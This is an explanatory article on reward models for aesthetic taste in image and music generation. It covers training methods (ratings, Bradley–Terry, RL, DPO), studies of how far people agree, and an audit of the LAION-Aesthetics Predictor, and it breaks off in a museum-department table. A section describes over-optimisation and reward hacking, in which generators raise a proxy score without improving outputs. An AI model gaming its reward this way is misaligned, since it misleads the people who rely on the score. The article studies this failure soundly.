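# Reward models for aesthetic and perceptual preferences in image and music generation

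## How a model of human taste is trained and used

A reward model is a neural network that takes an output, such as a picture or a piece of music, and returns a number that should predict how much people would like it. Researchers build one by collecting human judgements of many outputs and fitting the network to those judgements. They can then score millions of new outputs without asking anyone, and use the scores to adjust the generator.

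The method comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is best known for its use in chatbots. Lambert traces RLHF to problems whose goal is hard to specify (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). Taste is a clear case, because nobody can write down the rule for a good photograph or chorus, but most people can say which of two they prefer.

Ordinary training does not supply this. An image or music generator learns by imitating a huge collection of existing works, dull and botched ones included. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, point out that the standard training objective for image generators does not directly measure composition, texture or style, and Herremans and Roy (2025), in *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences*, make much the same complaint about music. A reward model fills the gap with a proxy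 score, an automatic number that stands in for human judgement. (Engineers can also build proxy scores by hand, without any ratings.)

### From a prompt to a picture or a piece of music

Most current image generators start from random noise and remove it in steps. A text encoder first turns the prompt into a list of vectors. A second network then removes the noise from a latent, a compressed grid of numbers that a decoder can expand into a picture. *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (2026) describes the now common training method, flow matching, which blends the latent of a real picture with noise in some proportion and trains the network to predict the difference between the two. A network that can do this at every level of noise can generate a picture by starting from pure noise, estimating the direction towards a picture, moving a little that way and repeating. Xu and colleagues take 40 such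 steps. The early steps, when noise dominates, determine the layout, and the later ones fill in detail. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt, so more candidates are always available.

Some music generators work the same way, but another large family generates sound as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model generates text. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) describes one of these, MusicGen, an open model that Meta released in 2023. A codec, a compression program with a learned encoder and decoder, splits a recording into 50 frames a second and represents each frame with four tokens, each an entry in a table of 2,048. The first token gives a rough version of the frame, and the other three correct the remaining error. One second of music therefore takes 200 tokens, and a 30-second clip takes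 6,000. A language model takes the prompt and predicts the tokens in order, drawing each at random from the probabilities it computes. It predicts four streams in parallel, one for each token position in a frame, with a small delay between them, so the clip takes about 1,500 steps instead of 6,000. The codec's decoder then turns the tokens into sound.

### Ratings and choices

In a rating task, a person marks one item on a fixed scale, often 1 to 5. The average of several people's marks is the item's mean opinion score. To fit a reward model to ratings, researchers usually minimise the squared error, (predicted score − human score)², over all the rated items. Xu and colleagues do this with a vision-language model, a network that takes pictures as well as text. It assigns a probability to each mark from 1 to 5, and the score is the average of the marks, weighted by those probabilities. If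 it assigns 10% to a 3, 60% to a 4 and 30% to a 5, the score is 4.2. If the person gave a 5, the squared error is 0.8², or 0.64.

Squared error is smallest when the model predicts the mean rating, so the model should give a picture that half the raters mark 1 and half mark 5 a score of 3, the same as a picture that leaves everyone indifferent.

In a pairwise comparison a person sees or hears two outputs, normally from the same prompt, and picks the better one. Choices come without marks, so researchers need a formula that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, though Ernst Zermelo had worked on the same idea in the 1920s:

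P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose two pictures score 1.2 and 0.4. The difference is 0.8, e^−0.8 is about 0.45, and 1/1.45 is 0.69, so the formula gives a 69% chance that a person prefers the first. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

Training adjusts the network to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. The loss for each choice is −log of the probability that the formula assigns to the chosen item. In the example, the loss is 0.37 if the person chose the first picture and 1.17 if they chose the second. A surprising choice therefore changes the scores more than an expected one.

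A Bradley–Terry model predicts which of two outputs people will prefer from only the difference between their scores. Adding 100 to both scores leaves the prediction unchanged, so a score of 1.2 has no meaning by itself. For this reason, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, have to shift their reward models to a common zero before comparing them. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only needs to put outputs in the right order, and that an ordinary two-way classifier can learn to do that too. The right order is enough for picking the best output in a batch, but the size of the gain in score also matters when a training objective weighs that gain against a penalty.

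It is unclear whether ratings or pairwise comparisons make better training data. A rating carries more information because it records how good an item is, not only which of two is better. Xu and colleagues trained two reward models from the same base network, one on ratings and one on pairs, and tuned an image generator against each. They report that the generator tuned against the ratings model produced finer texture and fewer artifacts (visible defects such as an extra finger), and they used ratings from then on. However, their evidence is a set of side-by-side pictures, and the two datasets differed in more than format. The prompts for the rated images came from portrait photographs, while the people choosing between pairs were told to put the match with the prompt first and beauty last.

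The usual test of a finished reward model is its pairwise accuracy, the share of human choices between two items that it predicts correctly. Random guessing gets 50%. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four image scores on two collections of human preferences. CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture matches a caption, reached 60%. HPS, a model fitted to human choices, reached 73%, and two newer scores, ICT and HP, reached about 88%. Part of that lead may be because ICT and one of the two collections both come from earlier work by Ba and others. No score can reach 100%, because people disagree. When people split 69 to 31 on a pair, even a perfect model gets 31% of the choices wrong.

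### Putting a score to work

The mildest use of a taste model changes the generator's training data but not its training method. Developers score a collection of pictures or recordings with the model and drop the low scorers before training. Modrzejewski and colleagues describe music developers filtering data this way with learned aesthetics predictors. Other developers keep the poor recordings but give the generator each clip's quality as an extra input during training, then request high quality when generating.

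Researchers also use these scores to rank finished generators. Xu and colleagues grade theirs with a judge model trained on more than 130,000 image–prompt pairs labelled by 80 professional artists. Tuning raised the generator's score from 55.2 to 57.8 out of 100. Human votes can check such a result. In an online arena where users choose between anonymous images from competing models, the same generator's Elo rating rose by 78 points. Elo ratings of this kind are rescaled Bradley–Terry scores, and on the standard scale a 78-point gain implies that the tuned version would win about 61% of votes against the untuned one. Modrzejewski and colleagues warn of circularity when one judge both supplies the training signal and grades the result. A held-out score, meaning a second proxy that was not optimised during training, is a partial safeguard.

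Best-of-N selection requires no further training of the generator. The generator makes N outputs for one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This takes N times as much computing as generating a single output.

A stronger method uses the gradient of the reward model's score, which gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the score. Developers can compute this gradient because the reward model is a neural network, and they can pass it back through the generator's steps to adjust the generator's weights. Ba and colleagues tune image generators this way. The method is poorly suited to token-based music generators, because each token is a choice among 2,048 table entries and can't be changed by a small amount.

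Reinforcement learning needs only the score itself. The generator makes outputs, the reward model scores them, and each training step makes the high scorers more probable and the low scorers less so. (GRPO, a common variant, compares each output with others from the same prompt.) Developers usually add a KL penalty, which charges the tuned generator for moving away from the original one. They maximise

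average score − β × KL(tuned generator ‖ original generator)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(p/p₀) over the tuned generator's outputs, where p is the probability that the tuned generator gives an output and p₀ is the probability that the original gives it. An output that has become twice as likely contributes log 2, or 0.69. A large β keeps the tuned generator close to the original. Diffusion and flow models have no simple expression for p, so Xu and colleagues instead penalize the squared difference between the two networks' predictions.

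Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model and trains the generator on the pairs themselves. For a preferred output x⁺ and a rejected output x⁻ the loss is

−log σ( β log(p(x⁺)/p₀(x⁺)) − β log(p(x⁻)/p₀(x⁻)) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), the Bradley–Terry curve again. Herremans and Roy explain where this comes from. The generator that maximises the penalised objective above has a known form: it gives each output its original probability times e^(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the score gives β log(p/p₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Subtracting one output's score from another's cancels that term, so β log(p/p₀) can take the place of the score in the Bradley–Terry loss. Diffusion models need a workaround here too. Diffusion-DPO, as Modrzejewski and colleagues describe it, replaces the probabilities with differences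 in how well the networks denoise the preferred and the rejected sample. *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) cautions that the method saves a training stage but leaves any bias in the human choices where it was.

### When the score rises and the liking does not

All these uses treat the score as human liking, but it is only an estimate. Over-optimisation means pushing a generator so far towards a proxy score that human judgement of the outputs falls while the score keeps rising. Reward hacking means exploiting a particular flaw in the score to raise it without improving the output, for example by over-saturating colours.

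In the harmless form of the problem, picking the output with the highest score still raises true liking, but by less than it raises the score. Suppose that liking varies across the outputs for a prompt with a variance of 1, and that the score equals liking plus an independent error, also with a variance of 1, both following a bell curve. The score then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 32 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so picking the top scorer of 32 raises the score by an average of 2.07 × 1.41, or about 2.9. According to Gao and colleagues, liking's share of this gain equals its share of the score's variance. Here that share is half, so liking rises by only about 1.5. The rest of the gain comes from error, because the top scorer tends to be an output whose error happened to be large.

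| Outputs to pick from | Rise in score | Rise in true liking | Rise in liking if the score had no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 32 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

This imaginary score would put 75% of pairs in the right order, close to HPS's accuracy on real choices. In this model, having more outputs to pick from never makes the user like the chosen one less, though the user is still disappointed.

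Training against the score can do worse, because the calculation assumes that the error is random and equally large for every output. Picking the best of a modest batch roughly meets that assumption, since the original generator could have made every candidate anyway. Training shifts the generator's outputs away from the kind that people judged for the training data, and the errors on these new outputs can be large and all in the same direction. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length in language models. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model will have learned that longer is better, and optimisation will keep lengthening answers past the point where it helps. Following the gradient leads to this kind of failure most directly, because the gradient does not distinguish a change that improves the picture from one that only increases the error.

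To measure the effect, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges, because collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. This happened with reinforcement learning and, at large N, with best-of-N selection. More comparison data reduced the fall, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the small models did barely better than chance. The popular KL penalty had an effect similar to stopping the training early and gave no better result for the same distance from the original model, although this finding may depend on their settings.

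Ba and colleagues tuned an image generator against CLIP alone. After 400 steps, the CLIP score had risen by 7.3%, while HPS had fallen by 2.8% and HP by 4.4%. Those drops suggest over-optimisation, but ICT, which predicts human choices about as well as HP does, rose by 6.2%. Held-out scores can warn of over-optimisation, but here they conflict on whether the images got worse, and people would have to look at the images to settle the question.

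How far it is worth optimising against a reward model depends on the data used to train it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL distance from the original model. Best-of-32 selection has a K of about 2.5, for which their theory caps the gain in liking at 2.2 standard deviations, just above the 2.1 in the table. Once K passes log M, further optimisation gains nothing and risks harm. More data raises the maximum gain very slowly, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the range in their experiments, increases √log M by only 40%. The curve fits their results closely, but plain log M fits almost as well for the smallest reward model. The experiments again used a large language model in place of people.

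*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that over-optimisation also occurs in language models tuned with DPO and related methods, with GPT-4 judging the outputs instead of people. The results follow the same curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning.

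## How far people agree with each other and with themselves

Most reward models give each output one score for everybody. That score can predict a person's choice only if the person shares the taste of the people who supplied the training data and would choose the same way on another day. Psychologists have measured how far people agree with each other and with their own earlier judgments, mostly using faces, paintings and voices. The amount of agreement they find limits how accurate a reward model can be.

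### Shared and private taste

Hönekopp (2006) argued in *Once More* that researchers had misread their own statistics when they reported, for years, that people largely agree about which faces are attractive. They had averaged many people's ratings of each face and found that a second group of the same size would produce nearly the same averages. But a large group gives stable averages even when its members barely agree. With 80 raters, the averages reach a reliability of 0.90, where 1 is perfect, even if the ratings of any two people correlate at only 0.10.

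Two people's ratings can disagree because their tastes differ or because they rate carelessly. To separate the two, Hönekopp had everyone rate every face twice, a week apart. Suppose three faces have average ratings of 3, 4 and 5, and one person gives them 3, 4 and 7 in both weeks. The extra 2 points for the third face reflect that person's private taste. If the person had given that face a 5 in the second week, the extra points in the first week would have been noise.

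The analysis divides the variance of all the ratings into parts. Shared taste is the variance between the faces' average ratings, and private taste is the variance from people's lasting departures from those averages. What matters is the balance between them:

private share = private variance / (private variance + shared variance)

In Hönekopp's first experiment, about 30 people rated 77 black-and-white photographs of faces from 1 to 7. Shared taste made up 34% of the total variance, private taste 33% and noise 18%. Most of the rest came from some people giving higher ratings overall. Private taste was therefore 0.49 of shared and private taste combined. This share was 0.56 in a second experiment with Asian, Black and white raters and faces, and 0.44 in a third with 100 students. These figures don't count differences in people's average ratings as taste. Counting those differences raises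 the private shares to between 0.57 and 0.65. Hönekopp found some reason to count them, since people who gave low ratings also tended to spend less time looking at the faces.

People agree less about art than about faces. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) used the same method with 95 women, who rated 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces. Among those told to follow their own taste, the private share was 0.36 for the faces and 0.74 for the paintings. The private share for voices is closer to that for paintings. In *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024) played 330 short clips of 22 trained singers to 62 listeners. The private share was 0.61 for lullabies and for opera, and 0.74 for pop singing.

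Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts*, compared five kinds of image directly. People rated how pleasing they found the images, and in another task they pressed keys rapidly to keep their favourites on the screen. The measure of agreement was the correlation between one person's ratings and the average of everyone else's. Bruder and colleagues recalculated it from the published data:

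| Kind of image | Correlation with everyone else's average |
|---|---|
| Faces | 0.85 |
| Natural landscapes | 0.60 |
| Building interiors | 0.40 |
| Building exteriors | 0.38 |
| Artworks | 0.31 |

People were about equally consistent with themselves for all five kinds, so noise does not explain the differences. In a second experiment, the same people judged both landscapes and building exteriors, and again agreed more about the landscapes. Vessel and colleagues suggest that faces and landscapes matter to everyone's daily life in similar ways, while responses to buildings and art depend on what each person has seen and learned. The voice study does not fit this explanation well. Bruder and colleagues expected listeners to agree most about lullabies, which exist all over the world, and least about opera, but agreement was the same for both, possibly because of the number of opera fans in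 their sample.

The private share also depends heavily on which items a researcher picks. When Hönekopp reanalysed only the faces with middling average ratings, the private share rose to 0.84. For the most and least attractive faces together, it fell to 0.35. The amount of private taste hardly changed between the two sets, but the middling faces differed little in average appeal, so there was little for people to agree about.

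### Rating the same things again

How consistent people are with themselves depends on the material and the time between sessions. Over a week, Hönekopp's raters had an average correlation of 0.72 to 0.74 with their own earlier ratings. Leder and colleagues found 0.80 for faces and 0.71 for abstract paintings. Bruder and colleagues found 0.49 for voices, with one listener below zero. *Development and validation of a standardized emotional music database* reports 0.78 for liking, based on 12 repeated music excerpts. All the singers in the voice study performed the same three melodies, which made the clips harder to tell apart, and that alone would lower the correlation.

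Pugach, Leder and Graham (2017), in *How Stable Are Human Aesthetic Preferences Across the Lifespan?*, asked 76 people aged 3 to 99 to rank sets of eight pictures by preference, then rank them again two weeks later. Undergraduates were the most stable, but still moved each picture by an average of 1.1 places. Elderly people moved each picture by 1.7 places, and children aged 3 to 6 by 2.1. Random ordering would give an average of 2.6.

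When people rate the same picture twice, they mostly judge it afresh rather than repeat a remembered answer. Pombo, Brielmann and Pelli (2023), in *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment*, tested this by giving each of 75 photographs a first name, such as Rose or Paul. Participants rated the photographs for beauty from 1 to 7, rated them again in the same session, and also rated them from memory, given only their names. The differences between the two ratings of a visible photograph had a standard deviation of 0.91. Ratings from memory were far less accurate, and removing memory's estimated contribution raised this only to 1.00. The result fits earlier studies cited by Pugach and colleagues, in which people with Alzheimer's disease often could not recognise pictures they had seen but had preferences about as stable as those of healthy people the same age.

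### When people can see what others chose

In the studies described so far, people judged alone, but outside the laboratory they often see a play count or a number of likes first. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a website called Music Lab to find out what difference that makes. It offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 visitors, most of them from a site for teenagers. Visitors picked songs to hear, rated each from one to five stars and could then download it.

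The site randomly assigned visitors to one of two conditions. In the independent condition, they saw only the names of bands and songs. In the other, they also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers split this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero, so they could compare how the same songs fared with eight similar audiences. They measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent condition.

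In all eight worlds, downloads were more unequal than in the independent condition, with popular songs getting a larger share and unpopular songs a smaller one. A song's share also differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the independent group, so its success was harder to predict. Both effects grew in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them in a grid. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could end up with almost any level of success.

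Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be stronger in real markets, where people see advertising, read reviews and talk to friends. Their experiment is a reason to distrust likes and play counts as training data for reward models. These counts partly reflect which items happened to get an early lead, and a model can't learn that from the sound or the picture. Collecting judgements from people who don't see each other's answers avoids the problem.

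### What else moves a rating

People can rate an item closer to the one they saw just before it. Alais, Rhodes and Van der Burg, in *Asia Pacific Conference on Vision 2016 Abstracts*, found that people viewing a rapid series of faces rated a face higher after an attractive face of the same sex. Pombo and colleagues found no such effect among photographs of very different things, but when their participants judged how squashed a series of ellipses looked, each answer leaned towards the previous one. Order therefore seems to matter most when the items resemble each other, as several pictures made from one prompt do.

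A rating also depends on the whole range of items in the test. *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (2023) reviews experiments in which the score for the same recording changed with the number of good or bad recordings around it, even when every listener also heard fixed reference recordings meant to keep the scale steady. A mean opinion score of 4 in one test is therefore not equivalent to a 4 in another, and a developer who pools ratings from several tests is combining different scales.

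The wording of instructions can have a large effect on ratings. Leder and colleagues told half their participants to rate images as other people would. That half gave paintings an average of 3.9 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.2 from the other half, and the difference for faces was about as large. The two groups ranked the faces in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.98 between their average ratings. For paintings the correlation was only 0.64, so the instructions also changed which paintings were rated highest. *Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ* (2025) describes a listening test in which one group gave muffled recordings much lower marks when they served as "anchors", the deliberately poor examples in such a test, than when they appeared among other muffled recordings. This was probably because the instructions had mentioned anchors by name.

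Familiarity tends to raise liking. Kattner and Gast (2022), in *Scaling preferences using probabilistic choice models*, had people rate 20 abstract paintings before and after a task that showed each one 19 times. The average rating rose from −0.3 to 0.6 on a scale from −10 to 10. One extra viewing may not be enough, since Pombo and colleagues saw no overall rise when people rated photographs a second time.

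Bruder and colleagues found that listeners with more self-reported musical training and interest rated singers more like the group did, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.40. They found no such link for speech. A panel of experts may therefore produce less noisy training data than the public would, but the data would reflect the experts' taste.

Mood and scale drift are harder to separate. A person may mark everything higher because they are in a good mood or because their idea of a 5 has changed. One reason for drift, according to *Adaptive comparison matrix*, is that raters don't know how good or bad the items will get, so they have to adjust their use of the scale as they go. In the experiments by Hönekopp and by Leder and colleagues, general shifts in a person's marks from one week to the next account for only 1% to 4% of the variance. But in both studies, people saw all the images before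 the rating began, so that they could settle on a scale. Paid raters working through a long queue don't get this preview, and probably drift more.

### Marks or choices

Pairwise comparisons remove some of these problems. A person who picks the better of two pictures uses no rating scale, so their use of it can't drift, and a generous rater and a harsh one can give the same answers. *Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions* adds that each answer depends only on the items in view, so raters don't have to remember the marks they gave earlier.

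Comparing every pair among 50 items takes 1,225 judgements. In best–worst scaling, people see a few items at a time and pick the best and the worst, and 50 such questions can be enough to score 50 items. Liang, Glover and Hawkins (2026), in *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*, found that people repeated their answers more reliably with this method than when they ranked a whole set, even after only a few minutes.

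Kattner and Gast had 145 participants rate the 20 paintings, choose between them in all 190 possible pairs, and then rate them again. The Bradley–Terry model fitted the choices well. It put the favourite painting 2.8 points above the least liked, which implies that 94% of people would prefer it, and 137 of the 144 people in the analysis did. Average ratings rose roughly in a straight line with the Bradley–Terry scores, so the two methods gave much the same answer about average liking. The reasons to use comparisons are therefore more about convenience and drift than about getting a different result.

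Comparisons lose information about how strongly people feel. If everyone slightly prefers one picture to another, the choices look the same as if everyone loved the first and hated the second. The Bradley–Terry model turns unanimous choices into a large gap in score, so a large gap can reflect wide agreement rather than strong preference.

A person may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no three scores can reproduce that cycle. Cycles are a minor problem for paintings. Among the 1,140 possible sets of three paintings, Kattner and Gast's participants produced an average of 39 cycles each, where random choices would produce 285. But in a second experiment, with 20 men's and women's faces, the Bradley–Terry model did not fit, and Kattner and Gast could fit the choices only by treating the gender of the face as a separate factor.

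### The limit on accuracy

If every pair in a test splits people 70 to 30, a model that gives each item a single score can predict at most 70% of the choices, by picking the majority's preference every time. When the splits vary, the limit is the average size of the majority.

Kattner and Gast published the votes for all 190 pairs of abstract paintings, and on average 68% of participants chose the more popular painting in a pair. A score that is the same for everyone could therefore have predicted at most 68% of the choices, even though nearly all the participants were consistent with themselves. The best image scores that Ba and colleagues tested predicted about 88% of choices correctly. People must agree much more about those image pairs than about the abstract paintings, perhaps because one image often matches the prompt better or has fewer defects.

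The highest accuracy a model can reach also depends on how the test counts votes. If people split 70 to 30 on each pair, two random people agree 58% of the time, close to the 60% agreement that the MusicRL project found for generated music. A perfect model would match one person's choice 70% of the time. Its accuracy rises to 84% if the test uses the majority choice of five people, even though it is no better at predicting what one user will like.

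Noise and differences in personal taste both reduce agreement between people's ratings, but collecting more ratings only reduces the noise. If one person judges a picture ten times, the random errors mostly cancel and the average approaches that person's real opinion. Asking more people brings the average closer to the public's average opinion, but no closer to any one person's. *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* reports that, for a large set of photographs, the average beauty ratings from two random halves of the participants correlated at 0.976, while two individuals' ratings correlated at about 0.40.

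We can use Leder and colleagues' figures to estimate the effect of each source of disagreement. In the table, we assume that liking follows a bell curve and that people choose whichever image they would have rated higher at that moment.

| Highest possible accuracy | Faces | Abstract paintings |
|---|---|---|
| One score for everyone | 75% | 64% |
| One score for everyone, if people never contradicted themselves | 79% | 67% |
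| A separate score for each person | 85% | 83% |

For the paintings, removing all noise would gain 3 points, while knowing each person's taste would gain 19. The 64% is also close to the 68% found in real choices between other abstract paintings.

An average rating hides this kind of disagreement, and the training data for image scores includes photographs whose ratings vary widely.

The limit is lower when the items are about equally good. By the same calculation, a single score could predict at most about 71% of choices between Hönekopp's faces, but only about 61% between the middling ones, if people are as inconsistent about those as about the rest. Reward models often face this harder task, because they usually rank outputs from the same generator and prompt.

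## The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor: one score behind many image models

The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor is a small program that gives any picture a score of roughly 1 to 10, which is the same for every viewer. LAION, a non-profit organisation that publishes open datasets for machine learning, released the current version in August 2022 to find attractive pictures in LAION-5B, its collection of nearly six billion captioned images from the web. The first version of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator released the same month, was trained on pictures selected with the predictor. Developers have since used it to filter many other datasets, and researchers use it to grade generated images.

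### One direction in a space of pictures

The predictor builds on CLIP, the OpenAI network that matches pictures with captions. CLIP turns each picture and each caption into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. OpenAI trained it to make a picture's embedding similar to that of its own caption and different from those of unrelated captions. Captions mention both what a picture shows and its style, so the picture's embedding holds a good deal of information about both.

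Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-AESTHETICS*, describes how LAION, which he founded while working as a high school teacher, trained small models to turn an embedding into a rating. Version 1 learned from 5,000 ratings of generated images. Version 2, the one most people now use, learned from more than 400,000 rated images. Its code, which appears in IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch*, stacks five layers but leaves out the nonlinear steps that normally separate them. A chain of linear steps amounts to a single linear step, so the whole network reduces to

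score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₆₈x₇₆₈ + b

where the x's are the picture's embedding and the w's and b are fixed numbers learned from the ratings. The code first scales every embedding to the same length, so the score depends only on the angle between the embedding and the list of weights. In effect, the predictor has one direction that means "better", and a picture scores well if its embedding points that way.

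Because the predictor is linear, a given change to the embedding moves the score by the same amount whatever else is in the picture. It can't reward blur in a portrait and penalize it in a landscape unless CLIP already encodes the two kinds of blur differently. LAION also tried nonlinear networks, which predicted the ratings slightly more accurately. Schuhmann writes that the team kept the linear model because its ranking of LAION-5B looked best to them.

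### Three sets of ratings

Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced the training data for version 2 to three sources:

| Dataset | Images | Average ratings per image | Who rated them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Visual Analysis (AVA) | 255,530 photographs | 210 | Members of a photo-contest site |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 generated images | 1.2 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
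| LAION-Logos | 26,730 logos and similar images | 1.5 | 18 volunteers |

AVA (Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin, 2012) is the oldest. Its photographs and ratings come from DPChallenge, an English-language site where photographers enter themed contests and members rate the entries from 1 to 10. Every photograph has at least 78 votes, and some have more than 500.

For Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, volunteers used a bot on the chat service Discord to generate pictures and rate them. The 50 most active volunteers gave 87% of the ratings. The dataset's documentation warns that their taste will "lean STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric".

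LAION added LAION-Logos to teach the predictor about lettering. In the published table, *aesthetic logo ratings*, volunteers gave each image separate scores for professionalism and for how much they liked it. One volunteer rated all of the first 39 images listed and was the only rater for 21 of them.

AVA supplied more than 99% of the individual ratings but only 60% of the images. LAION trained on one average per image, so a single volunteer's rating of a generated picture counted as much as 210 ratings of a photograph. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.40, about the figure given earlier for beauty ratings of photographs, then one person's rating correlates with the public's average at 0.63, and the average of 210 ratings correlates with it at more than 0.99. Random error in the single ratings largely cancels out over 146,000 pictures, but any taste shared by the 50 most active volunteers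 would still bias the predictor.

The raters also answered different questions. Schuhmann describes the score as predicting the answer to "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" DPChallenge voters judged how good an entry was for its contest. A fine photograph that ignores the theme can get low marks, and because the predictor isn't given the theme, it is trained to treat the photograph as poor. Murray and colleagues found indirect evidence that fit to the theme matters. Of the 20 contests in which voters disagreed least, 11 were "free studies", which have no set subject.

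Themes may have shifted the marks too. Entries in the contests "Despair", "Fear" and "Pain" averaged about 4.8, below the scale's midpoint of 5.5. Taylor and colleagues infer that a model trained on these marks may confuse a picture's mood with its quality. That is plausible, but the lowest average was for the peaceful-sounding "At Rest", and strong photographers may have avoided the gloomy contests. A low mark given because a picture is gloomy also still reflects a real preference.

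Averaging the votes also loses information. Murray and colleagues published the full spread of votes for each photograph so that others could study disagreement. Among photographs with similar averages, they judged by eye that the ones that split voters were more often unconventional. One entry in a contest called "Faceless" averaged 5.46 with a standard deviation of 2.3, because many voters found it funny and others may have found it rude. LAION used only the average. A photograph can't average much above 6.5 unless most voters like it, so few divisive pictures can have been high-scoring examples.

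### From filter to yardstick

LAION scored all 2.37 billion images in LAION-5B that have English captions, and published the ones above several thresholds:

| Minimum score | Images kept | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | 51% |
| 5 | 600 million | 25% |
| 6 | 12 million | 0.5% |
| 6.5 | 625,000 | 0.03% |

According to Schuhmann, the developers of Stable Diffusion trained Stable Diffusion 1 on the images that scored at least 5. The subset scoring at least 6.5 became popular for fine-tuning and for testing new training methods. These thresholds apply only to the version of the predictor that produced the scores. LAION lists 8 million images that score above 8 with version 1 of the predictor, so an 8 in version 1 is about as selective as a 6 in version 2.

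The predictor remains in use in late 2026. *Personalized Image Generation with Reasoning and Reflection* (2026) uses its average score to check that tailoring images to a user's taste has not made them uglier. *EZCAM* (2026), which describes software that looks for better camera shots, uses version 1 to collect and filter training examples because it is fast. It then tests the software with two newer scores that were not used in training. Other researchers have trained image generators directly to raise the predictor's score.

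The predictor is popular largely because it is cheap to use. Replicate, a service that rents out models, lists a price of about a dollar for 2,083 images on its *LAION-Aesthetics_Predictor V1* page, and anyone can run the program free on their own computer. A person rating one image every five seconds without a break would need about 375 years to rate all of LAION-5B's English images.

Much of what a web filter has to remove is also easy to recognise. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models* (2025) describes sorting 39 million images by score and looking at samples. Low-scoring images had too much text or too little colour, while high-scoring ones looked like professional photographs and paintings. A crude score can filter out such poor images well even if it can't tell which of two good pictures is better.

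The predictor is less convincing at fine distinctions. On 168 generated images in *VIF-Bench* (2026), its scores correlated at 0.50 with people's ratings of visual quality, while GPT-5, a far larger and more expensive model, reached 0.57. On 1,000 images that Baidu assembled to resemble ordinary web content, *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) gives a correlation of only 0.31, against 0.47 for two newer scores and 0.76 for Baidu's own model, which had the advantage of training on the company's annotations. The raters were art and design professionals who had passed a test of aesthetic judgement, so differences between expert and amateur taste may explain part of the gap.

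LAION's question does not seem to be the weak point. *Aesthetics in Visual Training Datasets* (Offerman, 2023), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared it with several alternatives with more support in psychology. Crowdworkers rated pictures of buildings under different instructions, ranked them, or chose between pairs. The alternatives did no better than LAION's question, and ranking did worse. The predictor's scores partly matched people's ratings but diverged at the extremes, which matters when a filter keeps only the top-scoring images. The samples were small and the thesis covers only buildings. It also tests a question that the DPChallenge voters, who judged most of the training images, never answered.

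### The museum test

Taylor and colleagues audited the predictor on three collections. They analysed LAION's published scores for the 1.2 billion images rated 4.5 or more, then used the predictor to score 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and 81,444 from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly Western art. They compared images above and below 6.5 because researchers often treat that score as the threshold for high quality.

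Only 177 of the museum's images reached it. They include 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours and 15 photographs. Hokusai and Hiroshige, two printmakers best known for landscapes, account for 55. The departments differ widely:

| Museum department | Median score | Scored 6 or more | Scored 6.5 or more | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 5.73 | 483 | 35 | 2,289 |
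| Photographs | 5.40 | 548 | 15 | 6,685 |
| Drawings and Prints | 5.06 | 435 | 13 | 60,889 |
| Asian Art | 4.93 | 1,240 | 60 | 30,597 |
| The American Wing | 4.86 | 474 | 49 | 12,292 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 4.72 | 12 | 1 | 37,709 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 4.71 | 0 | 0 | 6,191 |
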